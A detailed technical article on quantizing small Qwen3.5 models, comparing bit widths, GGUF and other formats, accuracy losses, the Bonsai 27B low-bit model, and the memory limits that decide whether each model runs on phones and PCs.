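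In the 0.8B, the embedding table has 248,320 rows of 1,024 numbers each, or about 254 million weights. That is about a third of the 773 million weights that ggml-org counts in the whole text model. The 2B's rows are twice as long, and its 509 million table weights make up about a quarter of the model. In the 4B, the share falls to about 15%. The vocabulary is this large partly because Qwen's models support 201 languages and dialects, and someone who writes only English still has to store all of it.

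Errors in this table affect every token, so many quantizers give it extra bits. This makes the 0.8B model much larger. With every weight at 4 bits, the codes would take 386 MB. Keeping the table at 8 bits raises this to 514 MB, and keeping it at 16 bits raises it to 768 MB. The 768 MB version averages 7.9 bits per weight but could still be labeled "4-bit".

In *When Good Enough Is Optimal* (2026), a paper on running Qwen3.5 on phone chips, Qualcomm researchers similarly kept the input table at 16 bits, the output layer at 8, and most other weights at 4. For the 4B model, the input table and output layer, which each hold a copy of the vocabulary, would together take 1.9 GB, about as much as the rest of the text model.

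### What the quantization schemes do

Most small Qwen3.5 downloads for PCs are GGUF files, and their names describe how the weights are stored. Q8_0 uses 8 bits for each weight and adds one 16-bit scale for every 32 weights, for 8.5 bits per weight. In Q4_K_M, the 4 means that most weights are stored in 4 bits, and the K marks a family of types that also compress the scales. The 4-bit type in this family divides each block of 256 weights into eight groups and gives each group a 6-bit scale and a 6-bit offset. With two 16-bit numbers for the whole block, this comes to 4.5 bits per weight. The M, for "medium", means that the file keeps some of the more sensitive weights at about 6.6 bits, which raises the average above 4.5.

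Many publishers also use an importance matrix. They run sample text through the model and record which weights most influence the result, and the quantizer then sets scales that keep the errors on those weights small. Hob-forge did this for two of its files, Q4_K_M and IQ4_XS. IQ4_XS spaces its 16 values unevenly to fit the weights better. It is the smallest file in the set, but on Hob-forge's Nvidia card it ran at a third of the speed of Q4_K_M.

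Unsloth, a company that makes software for training and running models, varies the number of bits more. *Qwen3.5*, its guide to running the models, states that Unsloth's 4-bit files keep important layers at 8 or 16 bits. To find out which layers matter, Unsloth quantized different parts of the model separately. Its *GGUF benchmarks* reports that quantizing the output weights of the Gated DeltaNet layers to 2 bits works badly and saves hardly any space, and that the attention weights are also especially sensitive to quantization. Unsloth ran these tests on the 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, so the ranking may differ in the small ones. It also changed its recipe three days after the small models came out, replacing the files for the larger models and dropping a 4-bit number format called MXFP4 from three of its file types. Files with the same label can therefore differ in quality, even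 from the same publisher.

Plain MLX conversions use the same number of bits for almost all weights. The uploader of *Qwen3.5 9B 4bit* did not compare it with the original model and tells users to treat the file as untested. mlx-optiq, a tool for Apple computers, tests how sensitive each layer is to quantization and assigns more bits to the sensitive ones.

The LiteRT-LM version of the 2B model stores the embedding table and most other weights as 8-bit integers (int8). It computes the delta rule in floating point, which fits Shin's finding that the Gated DeltaNet tables are sensitive to rounding.

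*Mirai's Qwen3.5-2B Medium Quantization* (2026) describes two steps that Mirai Labs, which makes a runtime for Apple chips, adds to 4-bit rounding. Before rounding, Mirai rotates each block of 32 weights, replacing them with 32 mixtures of the same numbers. If one weight in the block is 3.2 and the others are close to zero, the rotated block contains 32 numbers of about 0.57 or −0.57. The range shrinks from 3.2 to about 1.1, so the scale can be almost three times finer. The runtime applies the same rotation to the numbers it multiplies by the weights, and the two rotations cancel out.

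After rounding, Mirai Labs uses distillation, which briefly trains the quantized model to reproduce the original model's predictions. This lets the remaining weights compensate for some of the rounding errors, but it takes more computing power than plain rounding, which most people can do on a laptop.

### How much accuracy the 2B loses

Tests of quantized models often report KL divergence alongside perplexity. It shows how far the quantized model's predictions have moved from the original's. As McLeod (2026), in *Measuring Model Quantisation Quality with KL Divergence*, explains, both models assign a probability to every vocabulary entry at each position in a text, and the measure averages their disagreement over all positions. For one position it is

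$$D = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the original gives to entry $i$ and $q_i$ is the quantized model's. If the original is 80% sure of one word and gives another the remaining 20%, and quantization changes this to 65% and 35%, the divergence is 0.054.

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *G2PTQ*, measured that average for the 2B model at 4 bits. Their method adjusts the weights not yet rounded to make up for errors in those already rounded. The table shows their best results. The third column restates each divergence in terms of the two-word example, and the last gives the average score on seven sets of mostly common-sense questions.

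| Bits | KL divergence | An 80% preference becomes | Perplexity | Question score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0 | 80% | 6.58 | 59.6% |
| 4 | 0.054 | 65% | 6.98 | 58.0% |
| 3 | 0.18 | 51% | 8.20 | 53.5% |
| 2 | 0.84 | 20% | 19.99 | 37.8% |

The original model gave one word a clearly higher probability than the others. At 3 bits the quantized model no longer does, and at 2 bits it ranks the wrong word first. The choice of quantization method matters most at low bit widths. Simple rounding was not far behind at 4 bits, with a score of 56.1%, but it scored 38.1% at 3 bits. At 2 bits it made the model unusable, with a perplexity above 50,000.

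A low average divergence can hide a few large changes. McLeod compared a "6-bit" file of the larger Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which averages 6.89 bits, with an 8-bit version over 65,536 tokens. The mean divergence was only 0.010 and the median 0.004, but one token in a hundred had a divergence of at least 0.11, and the largest was 3.1. A few changed tokens rarely matter in a chat, but a changed digit could make a calculation wrong.

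Mirai's test of the 2B is closer to everyday use because it measures complete answers. Mirai ran MMLU-Pro, a large set of difficult multiple-choice questions, with thinking mode on and up to 81,920 tokens per answer. The original scored 61.2% and Mirai's 4-bit version scored 57.2%. Mirai wants people to use its version, so it had no reason to exaggerate the loss. Qwen's card gives the original 66.5% on the same benchmark, which suggests different test conditions but doesn't affect Mirai's comparison of the two versions. Liu and colleagues found a smaller loss of 1.6 points on easier questions without long reasoning, even though they used one scale for a whole row of weights and Mirai used small groups and distillation.

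### Smaller models suffer more

Liu and colleagues used the same method to quantize all four model sizes to 2 bits. A model made useless by rounding still scores about 29% on their questions, mostly by guessing, so the last column gives the percentage of the original model's margin above 29% that the 2-bit model keeps.

| Model | 16 bits | 2 bits | Share of the lead that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
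| 0.8B | 52.6% | 33.7% | 20% |
| 2B | 59.6% | 37.8% | 29% |
| 4B | 69.7% | 48.4% | 47% |
| 9B | 72.8% | 58.6% | 67% |

At 3 bits, the 0.8B model kept 66% of its lead, the 2B kept 80% and the 4B kept 88%. Files that quantize weights in small groups should do better at the same nominal bit width, but the smaller models will probably still lose more because they have less spare capacity to absorb errors.

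The 0.8B shows the effect at 4 bits too. mlx-optiq tested all four sizes on 200 grade-school maths problems from the GSM8K benchmark, comparing uniform 4-bit files with its own mixed ones. The 0.8B solved 11.5% in the uniform version and 27.0% in the mixed one, a difference far too large for chance. The two versions were within two points of each other for the 2B and 4B, and the 9B solved 90% with both. mlx-optiq did not test the unquantized models, so the total loss from quantization is unknown. The 0.8B comparison also favours the mixed file because it is larger, at 0.6 GB, while a uniform one should need only about 0.43 GB. There is little reason to save those megabytes with a model this small, since even an 8-bit copy would take only about 0.8 GB.

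The Qualcomm researchers provide the missing 16-bit baseline for the 0.8B and 4B. They used one scale per row, and these are their results with the standard way of computing the Gated DeltaNet layers:

| Test | 0.8B at 16 bits | 0.8B at 4 bits | 4B at 16 bits | 4B at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (lower is better) | 15.74 | 17.54 | 8.89 | 9.66 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 50.6% | 48.3% | 70.1% | 73.3% |
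| Common-sense questions | 51.1% | 49.0% | 65.5% | 65.1% |
| Questions about photos | 62.4% | 56.1% | 74.8% | 73.3% |

The 0.8B got worse on everything, most of all on photos. The 4B barely changed on common sense and gained three points on general knowledge. Rounding the weights can't add knowledge, so the gain more likely comes from how the test parses answers, and differences of two or three points shouldn't be given much weight. With the researchers' own faster calculation, the 0.8B scored 60.4% on photos, compared with 56.1% with the standard one, but the 4B did slightly worse.

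The 4B's score did drop from 83% to 78% on IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys instructions such as a word limit. That run also used the faster calculation. People who test a quantized model only on factual questions would miss the drop.

### What each GGUF file costs the 4B

Hob-forge measured the perplexity of six versions of the 4B on the same 120 chunks of Wikipedia text.

| File | Size | Average bits per weight | Perplexity |
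|---|---|---|---|
| F16 | 9.0 GB | 16 | 9.871 |
| Q8_0 | 4.6 GB | 8.5 | 9.832 |
| Q6_K | 3.6 GB | 6.6 | 9.887 |
| Q5_K_M | 3.1 GB | 5.8 | 10.009 |
| Q4_K_M | 2.8 GB | 5.1 | 10.030 |
| IQ4_XS | 2.6 GB | 4.7 | 10.094 |

Q4_K_M is 1.6% worse than the original at less than a third of the size. The Qualcomm version of the 4B was 8.7% worse on text from the same collection. This fits the expectation that giving each small group of weights its own scale loses less quality than using one scale for a whole row.

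The differences in perplexity between files are more reliable than the individual values, because the statistical uncertainty of ±0.16 comes mainly from the choice of text, and every file was tested on the same text. Hob-forge's argument that the whole set loses almost nothing is therefore weak, since it relies on the differences being about as large as that uncertainty. Perplexity also rises steadily from Q8_0 to IQ4_XS, as it would if the losses were real.

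A second reason for caution is that Hob-forge built the importance matrix for Q4_K_M and IQ4_XS from another part of the same Wikipedia collection, so these two files may do better on this test than they would on code or chat. The losses are still small. For the 4B, moving from Q4_K_M to Q6_K adds about 0.8 GB and removes nearly all of the increase in perplexity.

### The same file can answer differently on two chips

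The number of bits used to store the weights doesn't fully determine how good the answers are. The developer of the LiteRT-LM version of Qwen3.5 2B tested one int8 file on a device's main processor (CPU) and on its graphics chip (GPU). The model answered all eight test questions correctly on both when they were asked one at a time.

The developer then put the eight questions into a single prompt of 138 tokens. On an iPhone 17 Pro's graphics chip, the int8 version's first seven answers matched the full-precision model's word for word, including an arithmetic mistake. The full-precision model stopped there, while the int8 version went on to answer the eighth question correctly. On the main processor, the model answered only three of the eight, and it did exactly the same on a Mac.

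Both runs used the same quantized weights, so the weights alone can't explain the failure. The likely cause is the handling of intermediate results, called activations. The graphics chip kept them as 32-bit numbers, whereas int8 software for main processors often rounds them to 8 bits as well. The graphics chip gave better answers but needed several times as much memory. One prompt is not enough to estimate how often this happens, but it shows that testing a model with single short questions, as most people do, can miss the problem entirely.

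### Long reasoning fails first

Zheng and colleagues show most clearly which abilities disappear first. They quantized three models from Qwen3, the generation before Qwen3.5, to 3 and 2 bits. They tested the models in thinking mode, with up to 32,768 tokens per answer in most runs. The table shows results for the 1.7-billion-parameter model. AutoRound is an existing method that quantizes a finished model, and OnQ is the researchers' own method, which trains the model further after rounding.

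| Test | 16 bits | 3 bits, AutoRound | 3 bits, OnQ | 2 bits, AutoRound | 2 bits, OnQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school maths (GSM8K) | 90.6% | 83.8% | 87.6% | 11.3% | 79.1% |
| General knowledge (MMLU-Redux) | 74.4% | 64.5% | 69.8% | 31.9% | 55.5% |
| Harder maths (MATH-500) | 90.1% | 75.2% | 84.7% | 4.8% | 69.3% |
| Competitive programming (LiveCodeBench) | 53.5% | 26.9% | 41.8% | 0.8% | 19.7% |
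| Maths competition (AIME) | 41.9% | 14.4% | 32.6% | 0% | 10.4% |

With AutoRound at 3 bits, the model kept 93% of its score on grade-school maths, but only half on competitive programming and a third on AIME, a competition for strong secondary-school students. The last two tests require the longest reasoning.

Length matters because the model builds on its own output, so after an error it has to continue from text that the original model would not have written. If quantization made the model choose a wrong token once in every 10,000, a 200-token answer would be free of such errors 98% of the time, but 10,000 tokens of reasoning only 37% of the time. Real models can correct some mistakes, so this overstates the effect, but quantization also makes them worse at doing so.

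Some answers also never end. Before retraining, repetitions made up 6.7% of the 2-bit model's tokens in roughly the first 4,000 tokens of a response, and 21.1% beyond about 8,000. Just 100 steps of training on its own responses reduced this to about 1% throughout. Qwen warns that the 0.8B and 2B models can reason endlessly even without quantization, so running a low-bit copy of either in thinking mode is risky.

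Qwen3-1.7B uses full attention in every layer, so the exact numbers don't carry over to Qwen3.5, but the pattern probably does. Mirai's four-point loss with thinking on is consistent with it. Summarising emails on a phone can tolerate fewer bits than solving long problems.

### Bonsai 27B: a large model in 3.9 GB

A fixed amount of memory can hold a small model with more bits per weight or a larger model with fewer. Zheng and colleagues found that the larger model doesn't always score higher. Qwen3-8B at 2 bits averaged 70.7% across nine benchmarks, while Qwen3-4B at 3 bits averaged 76.3% and would take up about a quarter less space.

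PrismML, a company that specialises in models with very few bits per weight, claims a much better result with a bigger model. Its *Announcing Bonsai 27B* (14 July 2026) presents two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B, which takes up 54 GB at 16 bits. In the smaller version, every weight is either −1 or +1, multiplied by a 16-bit scale that 128 weights share. That is 1 + 16 ÷ 128 = 1.125 bits per weight, or 3.8 GB for 27 billion weights. With a 4-bit image encoder, the model comes to 3.9 GB.

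The other version is ternary, which means that a weight can also be 0. A choice between three values carries 1.585 bits of information, and the scale brings this to 1.71 bits per weight, so PrismML advertises a size of 5.9 GB. However, PrismML's *Ternary Bonsai 27B gguf* describes this size as an ideal, and the file format stores each weight as a 2-bit code. With the scale, the model uses 2.125 bits per weight and takes 7.2 GB, the size given in PrismML's *Bonsai 27B mlx 1bit*. PrismML says an app on an iPhone with 12 GB of memory can use about 6 GB, so only the 1-bit version fits.

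PrismML tested both versions on 15 benchmarks in thinking mode:

| Category | Original, 16 bits | Ternary | 1-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 95.3 | 93.4 | 91.7 |
| Coding | 88.7 | 86.0 | 81.9 |
| Tool use | 80.0 | 74.0 | 66.0 |
| Following instructions | 78.4 | 71.8 | 65.8 |
| Knowledge | 83.1 | 77.0 | 73.4 |
| Images | 72.6 | 65.2 | 59.6 |
| Overall | 85.0 | 80.5 | 76.1 |

The 1-bit version lost 14 points in tool use (operating other software), more than in any other category, although the announcement claims that tool use "stays within a few points of full precision". Maths held up best, the reverse of what happened to Qwen3-1.7B. Size probably explains part of the difference. In the 2-bit tests by Liu and colleagues, Qwen3.5 27B kept 84% of its lead over guessing, compared with 20% for the 0.8B.

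Ordinary quantization does much worse at this size. Neurohive's *Bonsai 27B* reports PrismML's scores for conventional files of the same model. A 4-bit file scored 84.99, practically the same as the original, but is 17.6 GB. A nominally 2-bit file scored 72.73 and is 9.4 GB, or 2.8 bits per weight. The 1-bit Bonsai scored higher than the 2-bit file and is less than half its size.

If the scores are right, Bonsai is also strong for a phone model. Results from Zheng and colleagues, who used the same testing software, suggest that unquantized Qwen3-8B would average about 84 on a similar mix of maths tests and 80 on the same three coding tests. It would need about 16 GB.

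No independent benchmark of either Bonsai version seems to exist. *Bonsai 27B*, a note that collects user reports, says the published scores are PrismML's own and advises testing tool use thoroughly before relying on it. Several people it cites saw no gain in speed over an ordinary 4-bit copy. PrismML reports about 11 tokens per second on an iPhone 17 Pro Max. Its table doesn't include either of the most useful comparisons for phone owners, Qwen3.5 4B at 8 bits and the 9B at 4 bits, which take up somewhat more space than the 1-bit Bonsai.

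## How much memory each model needs on a phone or PC

At about 4 bits per weight, with a few thousand tokens of text, the 2B model takes roughly 1.5 GB of memory, the 4B about 3 GB and the 9B between 6 and 7 GB. The 4B is the largest of the four models that is practical on an 8 GB device, because the operating system also needs memory. Download size is a poor guide to memory use. One 2B file used 1.5 GB when run on an iPhone's main processor and 5.3 GB when run on the same phone's graphics chip.

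### What takes up the memory

Besides the weights, the runtime needs memory for the KV cache, the Gated DeltaNet tables and working buffers for intermediate results. Hob-forge took the size of each from llama.cpp's logs while running the 4B on an Nvidia RTX 5070 graphics card:

| Item | 4-bit file (Q4_K_M) | 8-bit file (Q8_0) |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 2.58 GiB | 4.28 GiB |
| KV cache for 8,192 tokens | 256 MiB | 256 MiB |
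| Gated DeltaNet tables and input history | 50 MiB | 50 MiB |
| Working buffer | 70–96 MiB | 70–96 MiB |
| Total | about 2.9 GiB | about 4.7 GiB |

At 32,768 tokens, the totals rise to 3.7 and 5.4 GiB. The cache and tables are exactly the sizes calculated from the model's layout. The tables take 48 MiB, plus about 2 MiB for the short input histories. The totals don't include the memory the graphics driver reserves, so a 4 GB card would have almost nothing left at 32,768 tokens.

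Anyone who wants to ask about photos also needs the image encoder, the part of the model that turns a picture into tokens. Unsloth supplies it as a separate file, and Hob-forge leaves it out. In the 2B model, the encoder and a small module for predicting several tokens ahead together take roughly 0.6 to 0.7 GB at 16 bits. That is the difference between the complete model, at 4.57 GB, and a text-only version, at about 3.9 GB (estimated by doubling its 8-bit size of 1.97 GB).

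Long prompts can need far more working memory than you would expect from Hob-forge's figures. In a benchmark on the website of oMLX, a runtime for Macs, Qwen3.5-0.8B's memory use on an M5 Mac with 24 GB peaked at 1.8 GB with about 1,000 tokens, 3.0 GB with 32,000 and 4.4 GB with 64,000. The KV cache accounts for only about 0.8 GB of the 2.6 GB increase. The rest is probably temporary results from prefill and buffers that the runtime keeps for reuse. A runtime has little need to free those buffers on a Mac with 24 GB, so the increase might be smaller on an 8 GB Mac.

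### Why the file size misleads

The text-only versions for Google's LiteRT-LM runtime show how far peak memory can differ from file size. Their developer ran them on an iPhone 17 Pro, with weights at 8 bits and room for 4,096 tokens. The pages for Qwen3.5 0.8B, Qwen3.5 2B and Qwen3.5 4B give these results:

| Model | File | Peak on the graphics chip | Peak on the main processor |
|---|---|---|---|
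| 0.8B | 0.98 GB | – | 1.89 GB |
| 2B | 1.97 GB | 5.33 GB | 1.52 GB |
| 4B | 4.10 GB | 4.98 GB | 1.70 GB |

On the graphics chip, the 2B needed more memory than the 4B. For the Pixel 8a, the developer's explanation is that the runtime expands the weights to 32 bits. That can't be the whole reason on the iPhone, because at 32 bits the 2B's weights would take nearly 8 GB and the 4B's over 16 GB, far more than either model's peak memory use. The developer attributes the iPhone result to the 32-bit activations.

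The 2B model most likely used more memory than the 4B because its file contains more programs. LiteRT-LM processes a prompt in chunks of fixed lengths, with a separate program for each length, and reserves memory for every program, including any it never uses. The 2B file has eleven programs, for chunks of 1 to 1,024 tokens. The 4B file has six, because with the full set iOS killed the app on a 12 GB iPhone while the runtime was starting. The developer attributes that failure partly to the large vocabulary. Scores for all 248,320 vocabulary entries at 1,024 positions would take 1 GB at 32 bits each.

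On the CPU, the 4B model's peak memory use was less than half its file size, probably because of memory mapping, which lets the app read a file in storage as if it were already in memory. The operating system loads each part of the file when the app first reads it. It doesn't count these parts as the app's own memory because it can discard them and load them again from storage.

The developer doesn't say that these runs used memory mapping, but two details suggest they did. On the CPU, LiteRT-LM keeps a prepared copy of the weights in storage, about as large as the original file. *LFM2.5 2.6B*, the page for another model in the same format, reports that its 8-bit file loads on an iPhone only if the app has special permissions for more memory and a larger address range, because the weights form a single 2.87 GB block.

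The 4B may not run well on a 4 GB phone, despite its 1.70 GB peak. It reads nearly all of its weights for every token, so at 5.4 tokens per second it was reading about 20 GB per second. Phone storage is several times slower than that, so most of the weights must have been in memory during the run, even though the counter didn't include them. The 0.8B's higher figure probably comes from a different counter. The developer labels that figure "Peak RSS", a measure that normally includes the parts of mapped files that are in memory.

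Memory use also depends on the runtime. Majima, in *On-device LLM on iPhone*, ran the 2B at about 4 bits on an iPhone 17 Pro, generating 128 tokens each time. Peak memory was 1.28 GB with MLX, 1.48 GB with llama.cpp and 0.24 GB with Core ML, Apple's system for running models on its chips, including the Neural Engine. Majima wrote the Core ML software and recommends it for phones short of memory. But the weights alone take about 1 GB at 4 bits, so the 0.24 GB figure must exclude most of them. The MLX and llama.cpp figures are safer for planning because they are close to the size of the weights plus the cache.

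Google publishes similar measurements for its Gemma 4 E2B, a 2.58 GB file for LiteRT-LM. On an iPhone 17 Pro, memory use peaked at 1.45 GB when the model ran on the graphics chip and 0.61 GB when it ran on the main processor. On a Windows laptop with an Intel chip, the model used about 3.5 GB either way. Google's table lists only "CPU memory", so it may leave out some of what the graphics chip uses. Even so, the iPhone result suggests that a better conversion of Qwen3.5 could need much less than 5 GB.

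Liquid AI's *Peak Memory*, which documents a benchmark for phones and PCs, advises comparing memory figures only within the same platform and runtime. On Apple chips, the benchmark's main memory counter includes memory used by the graphics chip. On a PC with a separate graphics card, the benchmark reports system and graphics memory separately, so a buyer has to check each figure against the hardware.

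### The Pixel 8a

The 2B failed on the Pixel 8a, which has 8 GB of memory but had only about 3.8 GB available. Even the 0.8B, whose file was under 1 GB, needed more than that on the graphics chip. The developer recommends a phone with at least 12 GB for running the 2B on an Android graphics chip. The developer didn't try the 4B.

On the CPU, the phone lacked storage for the prepared copy of the weights. A 4-bit version of the 2B takes about 1.5 GB in llama.cpp, so it should leave more than half of the 3.8 GB free. The 4B takes 3.2 GB with a context of 8,192 tokens, so it would only just fit.

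### When iOS kills an app

iOS gives each app a memory limit. According to *Memorystatus Kills*, a copy of Apple's documentation for the core of its operating systems, the system kills a process as soon as it exceeds its hard limit. The check happens whenever the process takes more memory, so a short spike while the model loads is enough. To the user, the app simply closes. iOS also kills apps when the phone as a whole runs short, starting with the least important. Loading a large model can therefore make other apps restart the next time someone opens them.

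Apple lets developers request a higher memory limit, but it is available only on some devices, and the app still has to work on the others. Apple's documentation gives no figures. In *iPhone app memory limit seems capped to 6GB*, a developer who had requested the higher limit measured 6,144 MB on both an iPhone 16 Pro Max with 8 GB and an iPhone 17 Pro Max with 12 GB, which matches PrismML's figure of about 6 GB. The newer phone's extra 4 GB leaves more room for iOS and other apps but does not let a single app load a larger model.

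A small memory saving can determine whether a model runs. In the same post, the developer was testing Google's Gemma 4, which took up 4.4 GB after loading and left about 1.7 GB for processing. Cutting the store of reusable graphics buffers from 512 MB to 64 MB let the app finish a test with an image, a video and sound without iOS killing it.

Reports from other iPhones broadly agree. The recommended maximum for graphics work on the 12 GB iPhone Air is 8,192 MB, but *Metal recommendedMaxWorkingSetSize vs actual RAM on iPhone* describes a failed attempt to load a model with 7.32 GB of weights on it. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters worked. *Unable to load a quantized Qwen 1.7B model on an iPhone* gives a limit of 2 GB for the iPhone SE 3, which has 4 GB of memory. The 8-bit version of Qwen 1.7B failed after reaching only 900 MB, so something other than the limit may have stopped it.

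An app can also run out of address space while memory is still free. *iPadOS 26.4+ significantly reduced per-app memory limit from 6GB to 3GB* reports that apps on an 8 GB iPad could use about 6 GB before iPadOS 26.4, but then began to crash at around 3 GB. Apple engineers replied that the system was miscounting reserved address space, and later reported a fix in the fifth beta of iPadOS 26.6. Memory-mapped weights also take up address space, so a bug like this could stop a model from loading on a device with plenty of memory.

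The 9B is borderline even on a 12 GB iPhone. *Intelligence at pocket scale* (2026), a benchmark Artificial Analysis ran with Liquid AI, reports a peak of 6.9 GB for it on an iPhone 17 Pro, using llama.cpp at 4 bits or fewer and a context of about 4,000 tokens. It probably ran despite exceeding the 6,144 MB limit because llama.cpp memory-maps the weights, and the benchmark's counter includes mapped data that iOS doesn't count towards the limit. The benchmark accepted only models that should fit in 8 GB with 8,000 tokens of context, yet 8 of the 41 builds did not run on this 12 GB phone.

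Of the iPhones Apple was selling in June 2026, only the iPhone Air, 17 Pro and 17 Pro Max have 12 GB of memory, according to MacRumors' *iPhone 17's 8GB Limit Costs It These Two Siri AI Features* (2026). Thurrott's *iPhone 17 Family Gets RAM Upgrades and Memory Integrity Enforcement* lists 8 GB for all iPhone 16 models.

### Android slows an app down first

Android tries to use all of its memory at all times and keeps closed apps there so that users can return to them quickly, as Android Developers' *Memory allocation among processes* explains. The main processor and graphics chip share this memory. When memory runs low, Android discards file data that it can read again and compresses other data into zRAM, a reserved part of the same memory. If that doesn't free enough, Android kills processes, according to Android Developers' *kswapd and lmkd interaction*.

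Android 17 adds a limit for each app. Android Open Source Project's *Memory Limiter* lists the standard values, shown here next to the iPhone figures:

| Device memory | iPhone | Android 17, app on screen | Android 17, app in the background |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 GB | about 2 GB (developer's report) | 2 GiB | 1 GiB |
| 6 GB | 3 to 4.5 GB (estimate) | 4 GiB | 2 GiB |
| 8 GB | about 6 GB (measured) | 5 GiB | 3 GiB |
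| 12 GB | about 6 GB (measured) | 8 GiB | 4 GiB |

The estimate for 6 GB iPhones assumes that between half and three-quarters of the memory is usable, based on the shares developers found on 4 GB and 8 GB iPhones.

When an Android app exceeds its memory limit, the system first discards the app's mapped file data and compresses other parts of its memory, which slows the app down. The system terminates the app only if it keeps taking memory after using up a further allowance for compressed data, which is 3 GiB on an 8 GB phone. Discarding mapped weights slows generation because the phone has to read them from storage again for the next token.

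If someone asks a long question and switches to another app while waiting, the app's memory limit on an 8 GB phone drops from 5 GiB to the background limit of 3 GiB. The 4B model with an 8,192-token context takes about 2.9 GiB, not counting the memory the app itself needs. The limits apply to every app, and an app can't look up its limit while running.

Google introduced the limits on Pixel phones. In August 2026, Android Developers' *Preparing your app for broader memory limits* announced that more manufacturers would adopt them over the following year. It adds that higher memory prices are keeping the amount of memory in new phones flat or even reducing it, so 8 GB phones will probably remain common.

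From February 2027, Google may also make apps that use too much memory less visible in the Play Store or refuse to publish them, according to Android Authority's *Google's upcoming app memory limits could help budget phones run smoothly* (2026). The article says it is unclear how the rule will treat apps that run AI models locally. On an 8 GB phone, the limit is 3.5 GB for games and lower for other apps, Inven Global's *RAM-based limits applied per device* reports. An app meets its limit if at least 90% of its memory measurements over 28 days stay below it.

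Memory mapping may again help. Android Developers' *Memory usage (anonymous RSS + swap)* defines Google's measure as excluding data backed by a file in storage. An app that maps its weights could therefore stay under a threshold that it would exceed by copying them into its own memory.

Apps can also set their own memory limits. Off Grid's *Memory management* states that the app warns users when a model needs more than half of the phone's memory and blocks the model at 60%. On an 8 GB phone, the 60% limit is 4.8 GB, close to the Android limit. On a 12 GB iPhone, it would be 7.2 GB, which is more than iOS allows.

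### What a PC does when memory runs out

Windows and macOS have no comparable fixed limit for ordinary programs. Both compress data in memory and move some of it to disk, so a model that is too large usually slows the computer before anything fails. If macOS runs out of space for this data, it may kill a process that holds more than half of the compressed data, or ask the user to quit a program. On Windows, requests for more memory fail once both the memory and the page file (disk space used as extra memory) are full.

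Unsloth notes that llama.cpp can still run a model that doesn't fit in memory by reading weights from disk, but more slowly. If 2 GB of the weights have to come from a drive that reads 2 GB per second, every token takes at least a second longer, so a 200-token answer would take over three minutes.

On a PC with a separate graphics card, llama.cpp can put some of a model's layers in the card's memory and the rest in system memory. The model runs fastest when it fits entirely in the card's memory, because the main processor usually computes layers much more slowly.

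### Unsloth's requirements and measured use

Unsloth publishes the most complete list of requirements. Its figures are for total memory, meaning system and graphics memory combined, or unified memory.

| Model | 3 bits | 4 bits | 6 bits | 8 bits | 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B and 2B | 3 GB | 3.5 GB | 5 GB | 7.5 GB | 9 GB |
| 4B | 4.5 GB | 5.5 GB | 7 GB | 10 GB | 14 GB |
| 9B | 5.5 GB | 6.5 GB | 9 GB | 13 GB | 19 GB |

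The recommended 5.5 GB is sensible for the 4B at 4 bits. The model takes about 3.2 GB with 8,192 tokens of context, which leaves over 2 GB for the system. The 8-bit recommendation looks too high, since Hob-forge's 8-bit file needs about 5 GB with the same context and would fit on an 8 GB graphics card. The 6.5 GB recommended for the 9B at 4 bits is too low, because the model took 6.9 GB on the iPhone, not counting iOS.

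The list is also inconsistent. Going from 4 to 8 bits raises the 2B's requirement by 4 GB, although its weights grow by only about 1 GB. The same guide says that 12 GB is enough to run all four models at nearly full precision, yet lists 13 GB for the 9B at 8 bits. These figures are better treated as rough advice than as minimum specifications.

APEX LEARN's *BECoach* is a 4-bit version of Qwen3.5 4B for an iPhone coaching app. Its page lists 2.5 GB of memory use for a 2.4 GB file. That leaves only 0.1 GB for the cache, tables and buffers, so the figure can only apply to very short chats. The page reasonably recommends phones with 8 GB and warns of memory pressure on those with 6 GB, but it wrongly lists the standard iPhone 16 as a 6 GB phone.

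### The 4B and 9B on an 8 GB machine

The table adds up the memory needed to run the 4B and the 9B at 4 bits with a context of 8,192 tokens, including one photo. The text figures for the 4B come from Hob-forge's measurements. Those for the 9B assume the same average of 5.1 bits per weight and the same cache and table sizes as the 4B. The image figures are estimates based on the 2B, with a larger encoder for the 9B.

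| Item | 4B | 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 2.77 GB | 5.80 GB |
| KV cache, including the photo's tokens | 0.27 GB | 0.27 GB |
| Gated DeltaNet tables and working buffer | 0.15 GB | 0.15 GB |
| **Text only** | **3.2 GB** | **6.2 GB** |
| Image encoder at 16 bits | 0.7 GB | 1.0 GB |
| Working buffers for the image | 0.3 GB | 0.3 GB |
| **With one photo** | **4.2 GB** | **7.5 GB** |

A device sold with 8 GB of memory has 8 GiB, or 8.6 GB in the units used here. On an 8 GB iPhone, the 4B model with a photo stays well below the app limit and leaves more than 4 GB for everything else. On an 8 GB Android phone, it stays within the limit only while the app is on screen. It also needs more than the 3.8 GB that the Pixel 8a had free, so Android would have to close or compress other apps. An 8 GB Windows laptop without a graphics card could run it if Windows and the open programs used no more than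 about 4 GB, but a few browser tabs can be enough to exceed that. Roughly the same is true of an M1 MacBook Air with 8 GB.

Processing a photo with the 9B model would leave about 1 GB for the operating system, which isn't enough on any of these devices. Running it without the image encoder would leave 2.4 GB, but a laptop would still have to read from disk constantly. The text-only 9B should fit on a graphics card with 8 GB of its own memory, because the operating system mostly uses the PC's other memory. That would leave about 2 GB for the display and a longer context.

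The 4B model runs in 8 GB of memory at 4 bits, but the 9B runs in 8 GB only on a graphics card.

The last table applies the same arithmetic to other devices, assuming 4-bit weights and 8,192 tokens of text. A model runs comfortably if it needs no more than about 60% of the memory realistically available to it. "Measured" means a tester recorded the memory use on such a device, though not always with these settings. "Ran" means someone used the model without recording its memory use. All other entries are calculated. Photos add about 1 GB to the 4B model's memory use, which would make it too large for most 6 GB phones.

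| Device | Comfortable | Barely | Too large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone with 4 GB | 0.8B (calculated) | 2B (calculated) | 4B (calculated) |
| Phone with 6 GB | 2B (ran) | 4B (calculated) | 9B (calculated) |
| Android phone with 8 GB | 2B (calculated) | 4B (calculated) | 9B (calculated) |
| iPhone with 8 GB | 4B (calculated) | – | 9B (calculated) |
| iPhone with 12 GB | 4B (measured) | 9B (measured) | – |
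| Android phone with 12 GB | 4B (calculated) | 9B (calculated) | – |
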